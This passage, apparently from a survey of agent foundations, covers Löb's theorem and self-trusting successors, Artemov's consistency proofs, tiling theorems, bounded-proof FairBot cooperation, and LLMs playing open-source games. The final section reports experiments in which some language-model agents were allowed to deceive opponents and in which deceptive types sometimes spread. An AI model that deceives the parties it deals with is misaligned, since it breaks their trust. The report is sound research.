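Con(PA) does not ensure that "eventually" goals are met, even when PA proves that they will be. Suppose the successor installs a program because PA proves that the program will press a button at some point. If PA were consistent but proved a false Σ1 sentence, the program might run forever without pressing the button. The same problem affects the goal that every alarm eventually gets an answer. Adding a deadline can help. "Every alarm gets an answer within 1,000 steps" is a Π1 sentence, because a finite calculation can reveal any violation.

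Fallenstein and Soares use a similar idea for agents that add up utility over an infinite future. They discount later utility so that the total is finite. The claim that action a is at least as good as the fallback can be stated as follows: for all times s and t, the utility from a up to s, plus the most that could come after s, is at least the utility from the fallback up to t. If the utilities and discounts are computable fractions with a computable sum, each comparison is a finite calculation, so the claim is Π1.

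### An endless sequence of sound theories

With only Π1 reflection, the sequence of successors can go on forever without becoming unsound. Fallenstein describes a construction worked out with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and let

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

If ZFC is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). By the argument above, Tₙ then proves, for each Π1 sentence φ, that if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ is true. An agent that uses Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, which can approve one that uses Tₙ₊₂, and so on.

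It remains to show that these theories are consistent:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number for which ψ(n) is false. Then the extra axiom of Tₙ is trivially true, and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA. Working backwards, Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and T₀ to PA+n. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
2. ZFC has therefore proved that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
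3. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. This is a Σ1 fact, so ZFC proves it, and by step 2 ZFC proves its own consistency. ZFC is then inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. If some Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this as well as Con(Tₙ₊₁), so Tₙ would also be inconsistent. All the theories are therefore consistent.

They are also sound, because their only additional axioms are then true.

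Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before, but the loss is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. The sequence also depends on checking each n separately, because PA cannot prove that every Tₙ proves the consistency of the next. If it could, a Löbian argument would show that T₀ is inconsistent.

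### Artemov's proof of consistency

Sergei Artemov has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but denies that Con(PA) expresses what David Hilbert meant by consistency. In a nonstandard model, the quantifier in Con(PA) also ranges over nonstandard elements, whereas the code of a real proof is always an ordinary number. Artemov therefore represents consistency by an infinite list of sentences, one for each number n, each stating that n does not code a proof of a contradiction.

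PA proves every sentence on this list. According to *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), proving the list as a whole requires a selector, which is a computable function that produces a proof of the nth sentence for each n, and a verifier, which is a single PA-proof that the selector always succeeds.

Artemov's selector uses the fact that PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all formulas at once. Given a proof, it picks a level high enough to cover every formula in the proof, then shows line by line that each one is true, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction.

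One objection is that an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency, so such a proof is worthless as evidence. Artemov replies that the evidence comes from the informal argument, and that formalising it in PA only shows that it needs no assumptions beyond those of PA.

A second difficulty is that a much simpler selector also works. As in the earlier argument about Con(PA), it proves the nth sentence by calculation, unless n codes a proof of a contradiction, in which case it derives the sentence from that contradiction. PA can verify this selector too, although the selector gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. Artemov excludes such selectors by an informal judgement about which proofs are genuine. He points out that the usual view also needs an informal judgement to justify choosing Con(PA) over Rosser's easily proved consistency statement. The reply is fair, but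 needing such a judgement means that a verified selector alone does not establish consistency.

Another problem with his argument against Con(PA) is that it would also apply to ∀x (0 + x = x). The quantifier there ranges over nonstandard elements too, yet few would deny that the sentence expresses the ordinary law about numbers.

Artemov reports that Kurahashi and Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019 that PA cannot prove the consistency of PA+1, or of any stronger theory, by this method. PA can prove the consistency of some theories between PA and PA+1 this way. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) gives examples that add weaker, "slow" consistency statements to PA.

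Artemov's result does not remove the Löbian obstacle, though he says it removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. For any particular number t, PA proves "if t codes a proof of φ, then φ". If t does code a proof, φ is a theorem, and if it does not, PA can refute the premise. An agent can therefore rely on a proof it has in front of it. But the parent must approve its successor before the successor has found its proofs, so it needs the statement for all t at once. That statement is □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem still applies to it.

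### Self-trust with probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities does not need to prove reflection. Löb's theorem does not carry over from provability to high confidence, so an agent can trust its future judgements without already sharing them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a similar suggestion about a hypothetical "heuristic estimator", a procedure that revises its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. It might accept evidence that a good argument exists without seeing the argument, but nobody yet knows how to build such an estimator.

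Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust theorem for logical induction, the market-like method described earlier. Roughly, the method's present probability for a sentence, given that its probability for that sentence will exceed p on some chosen later day, is at least about p, and any shortfall disappears in the long run. If the shortfall persisted, a trader could keep making money by buying the sentence under that condition and selling it later at the higher price.

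An agent must be able to trust both its future beliefs and the choices it will base on them. Using probabilities does not remove every problem of self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic logic designed by Christiano and others is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

### Tiling results since 2025

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch theorems about when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

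The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, one action for every possible observation. If the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, a policy with self-modification is no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has no later decision to trust.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses each action separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and it would do better to modify itself so that it always pressed green. The theorem therefore assumes that there are no such traps. It also assumes that payoffs depend only on behaviour and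 that each self-modification fixes just one later action. The proof then compares fixing the later action now with leaving it open:

1. Fixing the action is no better than taking the best available action at that later point.
2. The agent expects its own later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available action.
3. So the agent has no reason to fix the action now.

The agent needs to know only the rule it will use to choose, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle. But step 2 is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers the case where this expectation is too low by ε, which can make self-modification look better by at most ε. For the agent to stop wanting to modify itself, the error would have to shrink to zero as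 it learns, for all available modifications together.

James Payor returned to agents that use proofs in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). His program accepts only successors that it can prove safe, and at first it cannot prove that it is itself safe. A small change to its rule lets it trust itself again.

Demski and colleagues want to extend their theorem to agents that are uncertain about the results of their own computations, starting from logical induction. A logical inductor's early beliefs are almost arbitrary, so it makes little sense to ask what the agent would have committed to at the start. The agent also has to treat its own changing beliefs as observations, but a sentence listing all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that deals with the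 second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem.

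## Agents with limited proof length

Most of the agents in the earlier problems search through PA-proofs of every length, which no computer can do. A real program has to stop searching at some point and act on what it has found. According to MIRI, some readers of the work on modal agents worried that some of its results would not carry over to finite computations. Barasz and colleagues had claimed that their theorems do carry over, but in 2021 they updated their paper to say that the versions for limited searches still lack proofs.

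Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two FairBots cooperate if their proof searches are long enough.

Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. FairBotₖ checks every string of up to k characters. If one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, FairBotₖ cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Unlike the original FairBot, it is an ordinary program that always halts.

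### Why a fixed limit breaks Löb's theorem

For any particular k, □ₖφ is a claim about finitely many strings, so PA can prove or refute it by checking them all. If PA is consistent, it never proves ¬□φ, but it proves ¬□ₖφ whenever ¬□ₖφ is true. For example, PA proves that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, although it cannot prove this of the original FairBot.

Löb's theorem fails for such a predicate. PA proves ¬□ₖ⊥ for each k, so it proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥. In general, if φ has no proof of at most k characters, PA proves □ₖφ → φ because the premise is false. By FairBotₖ's rule, PA proves "if there is a proof of at most k characters that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy, then it does". For a single k, this does not determine whether such a proof exists.

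Critch treats k as a variable because PA has to prove the implication for all large k, and a finite proof cannot check strings separately for each one.

Proof length also matters within the argument, at the step that uses D3 to go from □φ to □□φ. A proof of □φ may be much longer than the proof of φ, so an agent may find the proof of φ but stop before it finds one of □φ.

### Counting characters

Critch replaces the derivability conditions with versions that track proof length. In the table, c is a constant, and E is an increasing function that measures how much longer a proof becomes when PA verifies it.

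| Condition | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| D1 | If φ has a proof of k characters, then □ₖφ has a proof of at most E(k) characters. |
| D2 | PA proves □ᵢ(φ → ψ) → (□ⱼφ → □ₕψ), where h = i + j + c. |
| D3 | PA proves □ₖφ → □ₑ□ₖφ, where e = E(k). |

He also needs a rule for general statements. A proof of ∀x φ(x) gives a proof of φ(k) for each number k. For a fixed formula φ, the extra length is at most proportional to log k, which is about the number of binary digits in k (logarithms here are to base 2).

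The size of E depends on how the system writes numbers. In Isaacson's stroke notation, even the code of 0 = 0′ takes 3,901 characters to write. The code of a proof of k characters is around 13ᵏ, so a sentence that names the proof is exponentially longer than the proof. Ordinary positional notation avoids this, because the number of digits in the code is proportional to k. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* also assumes that PA can check a proof in a number of characters proportional to k, so that E(k) is a constant times k.

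### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function. Suppose that PA proves, for all k above some threshold,

□ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k).

Suppose also that f grows fast enough that, for every constant c, f(k) is larger than E(c log k) once k is large enough. Then there is another threshold such that PA proves p(k) for all k above it.

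The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but gives each box a limit on proof length. It uses an intermediate limit m, depending on k, that must eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k while E(m) stays well below f(k). If f(k) = k and E multiplies lengths by a constant, m = ⌊√k⌋ works.

The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which PA proves ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)). In the table, l is a length proportional to log k, e is E(m), and n is f(k). Each line holds for all sufficiently large k.

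| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ₗ(ψ(k) → (□ₘψ(k) → p(k))) | one general proof from the diagonal lemma, applied to k |
| 2 | □ₘψ(k) → □ⱼ(□ₘψ(k) → p(k)), where j = m + l + c | D2 with lengths, from 1 |
| **3** | **□ₘψ(k) → □ₑ□ₘψ(k)** | **D3 with lengths** |
| 4 | □ₘψ(k) → □ₙp(k) | D2 with lengths, from 2 and 3, since j + e + c is less than n |
| 5 | □ₘψ(k) → p(k) | the assumption, from 4 |
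| 6 | ψ(k) | the diagonal lemma, from 5 |
| 7 | □ₘψ(k) | the proof of line 6, applied to k |
| 8 | p(k) | from 5 and 7 |

Line 7 relies on k being a variable. Lines 1 to 6 form a single proof that covers all large k, and its length does not depend on k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters, which is less than m. PA therefore has a proof of ψ(k) that fits within the limit named in ψ(k).

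If E is exponential, E(c log k) is a power of k, so the growth condition requires f to outgrow every power of k. The theorem would then not apply to f(k) = k. An inefficient notation for numbers would therefore be enough to block this proof of cooperation.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* states the condition for a linear E too weakly. It requires f(k) to exceed c log k for some positive constant c, but this has to hold for every positive c. If c is very small and proofs must contain their conclusions in full, a proof of f(k) characters is too short to contain the numeral for k. The assumption □ₙp(k) → p(k) is then trivially true for any formula that mentions k, including a false one.

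### FairBots with a limit

Let p(k) be the sentence that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy. By FairBotₖ's rule, PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. The theorem applies with f(k) = k, so the two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold.

Agents may defect if their proof length limit is below the threshold. FairBot₁₀ presumably defects even against CooperateBot, since no reasonable proof system can prove anything about a program in ten characters.

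Neither Critch's theorem nor its proof gives the value of the threshold. For his example of a large limit, k = 10¹⁰⁰, log k is only about 332, and the intermediate limit m can be 10⁵⁰. Even if verifying a proof took a million times its length, E(m) would be 10⁵⁶, still far below k. The constants would have to be enormous to use up this margin, but nobody has computed them. Critch, Dennis and Russell list calculating concrete proof lengths as an open problem.

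They also asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two copies of FairBotₖ would do. About 95% expected both searches to fail, even after discussing the question in small groups for five minutes. The most common reason was that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on forever. The theorem avoids this regress through ψ(k), which refers to its own proof.

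Checking all strings of up to k characters takes time exponential in k, so no computer could finish the search when k is large. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that if both programs check the known proof of cooperation first, they will find it in a fraction of a second. This works when the designers of each program anticipated the other program, but it gives no general method for programs whose designers did not.

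The last arXiv version of Critch's paper dates from August 2016. The journal version, retitled *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), presents the result as one about any proof system with bounded resources, such as formal verification software.

### Cooperation between different agents

Two agents may have different designs and different limits on proof length. If one agent's limit m is vastly larger than the other's limit n, the second agent may be unable to complete any proof about the first. For example, the source code of FairBotₘ contains the number m, so a proof about it needs at least about log m characters, which may be more than n.

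Critch therefore lets the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's source code. Let G be an increasing function, and write |Y| for the length of Y's source code. An agent Aₖ is G-fair if PA proves that Aₖ cooperates with Y whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(|Y|) characters that Y cooperates with Aₖ. A G-fair agent may search for proofs in any way and may also cooperate in other cases.

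If G grows fast enough compared with E, then for any two G-fair agents A and B there is a threshold above which Aₘ and Bₙ always cooperate with each other, whatever m and n are. To prove this, let p(k) say that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate for all m and n greater than k:

1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k/4 characters, and take any m and n greater than k.
2. Applying this proof to m and n gives a proof that Aₘ cooperates with Bₙ. It is at most about twice as long, plus a multiple of log m and a multiple of log n.
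3. Bₙ accepts proofs of up to n + G(|Aₘ|) characters. The n covers the doubled proof and the multiple of log n, and G(|Aₘ|) covers the multiple of log m. So Bₙ cooperates.
4. By the same argument, Aₘ cooperates. Hence p(k) holds.

PA can carry out this argument for all large k, so the parametric theorem applies with f(k) = k/4.

### Other rules with a limit

Critch, Dennis and Russell also study CUPODₖ ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), an agent that seems more generous than FairBotₖ. It defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. But two copies of CUPODₖ defect against each other when k is large, as they do when proof length is unlimited.

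The limit on proof length can change whether an agent cooperates. CUPOD₁₀ cooperates with DefectBot and gets a payoff of 0, because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

A match between FairBotₖ and CUPODₖ shows how much harder the bounded theory is. Without limits, let F mean that FairBot cooperates and C that CUPOD does:

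F ↔ □C and C ↔ ¬□¬F.

Substitution gives F ↔ □¬□¬F. Since □¬□φ is equivalent to □⊥ for every φ, F is equivalent to □⊥ and C to ¬□⊥. FairBot therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture the same outcome when proofs are limited to k characters, for large k, but have not proved it. Any other outcome would require one agent to find a proof, within that limit, that the other agent's search fails, and the equivalence with □⊥ has no counterpart for limited proofs that rules this out.

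CIMCICₖ, another of their agents, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates with its copy and with FairBotₖ. In both cases, adding a few lines to a proof of mutual cooperation gives the proof that each agent looks for. If these lines take c characters and k is at least 2c, a proof of at most k/2 characters stays within the k-character limit after they are added, so the parametric theorem applies with f(k) = k/2.

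The results also hold when agents act with some randomness. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When k is large, two copies of this agent both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these are 0.8 and 0.81.

Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that companies and governments could face similar situations when they open their internal rules to each other. Two organisations that cooperate only because they know too little to predict defection might start to defect once they can see each other's rules, so they should adopt rules more like FairBot's before becoming transparent. This is an analogy, since the theorem requires each side to derive conclusions about its own derivations and to measure their length.

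### Provable Σ1-completeness with feasible proofs

Critch's conditions still use PA, which can prove that extremely large numbers exist. Logicians have studied weaker theories whose provably total functions grow slowly enough to match feasible computation. One of them, IΔ₀ + Ω₁, allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers and has an axiom that x^(log x) exists for every x. It can prove that a number exists if its length is polynomial in the length of x. It cannot prove that 2ˣ always exists, because the length of 2ˣ is about x, which is exponential in the length of x.

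This theory proves D1, D2 and D3 for its own provability predicate, if that predicate uses an efficient notation for numbers. D3 holds because a proof is quick to check, and the record of the check can be turned into a proof that is only polynomially longer. Löb's theorem therefore holds. The implication σ → □σ also holds when σ is the statement that a program has a finished run with output 1, because the run is a record that the theory can check quickly.

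Other Σ1 formulas are harder. When φ(y) begins with a bounded quantifier "for every x ≤ y", PA proves φ(y) → □φ(ẏ) by joining together one proof for each number up to y. The combined proof is exponentially longer than the numeral for y, and the weaker theory cannot show that such a long proof exists.

Rineke Verbrugge connected this difficulty to an open question about computation. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check quickly. In coNP, every "no" has one. Most researchers believe that these classes differ. If they do, IΔ₀ + Ω₁ does not prove φ(x) → □φ(ẋ) for every Σ1 formula. A simple version of the argument runs as follows:

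1. Let φ(x) say that x codes a propositional formula that is true under every assignment of truth values. The quantifier over assignments is bounded, and the problem is as hard as any in coNP.
2. Suppose the theory proves φ(x) → □φ(ẋ). By a theorem of Rohit Parikh, it can then also bound the proof that □φ(ẋ) asserts, and the length of this proof is at most a polynomial in the length of x.
3. Every such propositional formula therefore has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The theory is sound, so no other formula has one.
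4. These proofs are the certificates that NP requires, so NP = coNP.

Verbrugge's result concerns formulas like Rosser's, which express that one sentence has a proof smaller than any proof of another. Solovay's theorem relies on such comparisons, and it is still open whether GL is exactly the provability logic of IΔ₀ + Ω₁.

The same question affects what PA can prove about FairBotₖ in a reasonable space. If FairBotₖ cooperates, PA can prove this in about E(k) characters, but a proof that it defects may have to be far longer. For example, an opponent might try every assignment of truth values to a propositional formula and cooperate if one makes the formula true. If such an assignment exists, a short proof can state it and show that the opponent cooperates, so FairBotₖ cooperates for a moderately large k. If none exists, FairBotₖ defects. If all such defections had short proofs, those proofs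 would certify that the formulas have no satisfying assignment, and NP would equal coNP. PA can still prove every defection when searches have a limit, but unless NP = coNP, some of the proofs are too long for any agent with a comparable limit to find.

### Running the opponent instead

An agent can also simulate its opponent instead of searching for proofs. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and that result then passes back through the earlier simulations. This takes about 1/ε steps on average.

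Such an agent is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, a player who always defects against it gets 3ε + (1 − ε). If ε is at most 1/2, this is at most 2, so switching to DefectBot gains nothing.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) asked whether this agent cooperates with agents that use proofs. Let F mean that FairBot cooperates, and let S mean that the simulating agent cooperates. FairBot's rule gives □S → F. The simulating agent either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so F → S. Together these give □S → S, so PA proves S by Löb's theorem, and both agents cooperate.

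CIMCIC needs no such argument, because the implication it looks for follows directly from the simulating agent's code. PrudentBot's rule must change, because the simulating agent sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the usual test. Oesterheld lets PrudentBot accept an opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the simulating agent then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

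Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length. The parametric theorem covers the bounded case for FairBotₖ, since the same two steps show that □ₖS → S holds for every k. The simulating agent would still have to wait for FairBotₖ's search to finish, so the pair is no faster than two copies of FairBotₖ.

### Language models that read programs

Large language models can also read and write code, and since 2025 researchers have tested them in games between programs. The models estimate what an opponent will do by reading its code, without proving anything about it.

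In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can predict how such programs behave. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with class names and comments removed from the code, and 84% of the time with all names replaced by random strings. Some weaker models scored below 50% on this yes-or-no question unless they reasoned step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

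The test is easier than FairBot's task in that the opponent is a fixed program that always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program that is predicting the model. An error rate of 12% or more would also remove FairBot's protection against exploitation, which depends on never accepting a false proof.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that received each other's source code. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches each agent could rewrite its program after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents were instructed only to maximise their score, some also had to avoid deception, and others were allowed to deceive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The programs inspected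 the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards.

Most of this cooperation therefore seems to come from repetition, and it does not show that language models can cooperate in a one-shot game by reading each other's code. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the type that only maximised its score always won. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but their simulations compare only three types of agent, whereas Tennenholtz's definition requires that no other program would do better.

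In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to improve a program step by step against the opponent's current code. After each attempt, the model receives the program's score and the results of tests that check whether the code runs properly. Lin and colleagues report success in several coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. These tasks mainly require the players to find a common plan, so the results provide little evidence about how well the programs would resist an opponent that gains by defecting.

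Neither project uses formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models can meet safety conditions that a machine can check. A model could also write the proof, and a small, reliable program could check it. FairBotₖ's guarantee would still hold, because it depends only on the checker, not on how the agent found the proof.
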